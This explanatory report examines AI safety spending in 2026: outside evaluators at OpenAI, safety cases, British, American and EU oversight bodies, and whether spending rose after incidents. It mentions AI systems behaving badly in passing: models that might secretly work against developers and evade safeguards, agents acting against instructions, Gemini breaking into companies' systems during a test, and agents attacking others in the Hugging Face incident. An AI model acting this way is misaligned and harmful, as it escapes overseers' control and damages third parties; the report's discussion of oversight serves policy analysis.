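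Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, and had been volatile since they began trading on 19 November. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later fell to about $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once its closest allies.

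Anthropic's founders would have some protection if shareholders objected. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), a company the founders own has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. These rules allow the founders to put safety before profit but do not require it.

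Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing even when this hurt the company, that at other times it has not, and that in some cases it had little choice.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations that it chose: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers several of the most important problems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

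- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models while they are in training.

The evaluators have narrower access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

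Apollo will publish two reports, and thezvi quotes its account of the rules for publishing them. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

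thezvi welcomes the evaluations and thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement cites its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention the pledge. The accord asks for an outside evaluator but not for employee-like access, so OpenAI can keep the weaker promise without keeping the stronger one.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR had already produced the estimate that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed. This estimate drew attention to the company's own part in the race, so Anthropic evidently did not limit METR to findings that would reassure the public.

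OpenAI has also proposed to require safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on testers looking for faults. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to produce them.

A safety case can only be as good as the research behind it. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If the institute is right, an honest developer could not yet write a convincing safety case for such a system, and might have to wait for work like the two-year study. A strict requirement for safety cases would therefore give every developer a commercial reason to fund long-term safety research, while a lenient one would mainly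 encourage them to write better documents.

### Governments

Britain has invested most consistently in evaluation. In 2023, its government set up the organisation that became the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and by its own account it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. According to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its current budget is about $80 million a year, eight times that of its American counterpart.

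In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. At about $1.30 to the pound, the money would almost double the institute's budget if spread over two years, or raise it by about half if spread over four.

The money is part of a larger package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security. The largest item, £165 million for protection against biological threats, comes with up to £200 million in credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK had asked for more funding for the institute and welcomed the decision. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents in which AI agents act against instructions.

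Some of these projects can be finished quickly, but others will take years. The new biological laboratory will need a building, equipment and specialists, and the agent unit will need people who can work out from a model's records what it did. The credits save the government money, but they make a body meant to protect the public partly dependent on gifts from companies whose models may add to the danger.

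The institute has expertise but little power. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes how the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but companies could decline. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. It relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, which could make it reluctant to criticise them in public.

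Even so, its staff were ready to advise the government when it wanted advice. Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although the institute remained "highly uncertain". Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and the institute is to propose international standards to the G20 group of large economies. If the government had only started hiring in the summer of 2026, it would have had far fewer people able to do this work.

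The United States has changed the name and purpose of its AI safety centre more than its budget. Congress allowed the original AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for promoting American industry and assessing foreign systems. By November 2026 the American body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its annual allocation was still about $10 million. These appear to be the same organisation, and if so, its budget has not grown while the systems it studies have become far more capable.

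President Trump wants to win the race with China, which may explain this restraint, but keeping the evaluation centre small does not obviously help the United States win. The centre's tests could find weaknesses that a rival might exploit, and $10 million is too little to affect the speed of American companies.

The European Union has given stronger powers to its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office began with a budget of about €46.5 million and, by the Commission's count, had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many of them promote AI or work on other parts of the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

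Effective government oversight of AI needs both legal powers and technical expertise. The British institute can recognise a dangerous model but cannot make a company change it. The EU can impose a fine, but it needs enough specialists to prove its case. The American centre has little money and no power to block a release.

### How much developers spend

There appear to be no audited year-by-year figures for any AI developer's safety spending. American accounting rules require public companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not to break that spending down by purpose. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but he did not give a percentage.

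The table below sets government evaluation budgets beside one large figure from each of two developers, as a guide to scale only. Anthropic's figure covers only computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI's is the cash it expects to spend beyond what it takes in, so neither is a total cost. The British figure excludes the new money.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| American evaluation centre | About $10 million a year |
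| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI's expected net outflow of cash | $45 billion in 2026 |

The Indian Express reports the Anthropic figure from the company's prospectus. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) takes the OpenAI figure from a news report based on unnamed sources. If that figure is right, OpenAI will use up as much cash every two hours as the American centre receives in a year.

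Anthropic has enough money to be patient. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, whereas OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI paused too, though the research on factories would suggest that a company with more cash finds it easier to protect safety work. A comparison of two companies cannot separate the effect of money from differences in their leaders, models and incidents.

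Even a complete account of safety budgets would omit one of the largest costs of safety, the sales lost when a developer delays a model. If each of the 100 employees that Anthropic moved costs $1 million a year, including computing power, together they cost $100 million a year. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its next model would have raised that by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales, nearly eight times the annual cost of those employees. The 10 per cent is invented, but a developer could lose far more money through safety delays than it spends on its safety budget.

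A safety budget would also be hard to define. When engineers train a model to follow instructions, they make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could double its reported safety spending by relabelling existing work. Staff numbers and computing power would be harder to manipulate if outsiders checked how people spent their time. A developer could report how many people work on projects that need more than a year, how many of them it lent to release testing, and how many came back. Readers could use the last two numbers to tell whether the developer had postponed long-term work or cut it, which they can rarely do from current disclosures.

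### Whether spending rose before or after the incidents

Most of the increases announced in 2026 came after that summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in August, pledged in September to admit evaluators, and moved more people to safety work in the following months. The British government announced its new money in October. No particular incident caused Anthropic's November delay, but Amodei had already written that the Hugging Face attack helped change his mind about the pace of development.

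The companies may have acted when they learned of the incidents, or after the incidents became public. Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Disclosure dates are therefore weak evidence of when a company learned of a problem, or of whether it quietly changed anything in the meantime.

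Announcements also give a biased picture of spending, because companies have much more reason to publicise new safety measures after an embarrassing incident than to announce routine research. Some of the spending may also have risen because models became more capable, which would have justified more safety work even without an incident. In a lawsuit filed in November, the state of California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth and speed before safety. The state still has to prove these claims.

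Developers and governments also invested before the incidents. OpenAI's superalignment team and the British institute both began in 2023, when models could do much less harm. OpenAI dissolved its team within a year, while the institute survived and grew. One difference is that the institute did not have to compete with a product team for money and computing power. Two cases cannot establish that this was the reason, but it is worth considering for a developer that wants its long-term research to last.

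After the incidents, developers mostly paid for quick work, such as repairs, monitoring, security and evaluations lasting a few months. That was sensible, because a company whose agents have just attacked someone needs to contain them immediately. But if developers raise their spending on slow research, such as two-year studies, only after something goes wrong, the results will arrive several generations of models later.
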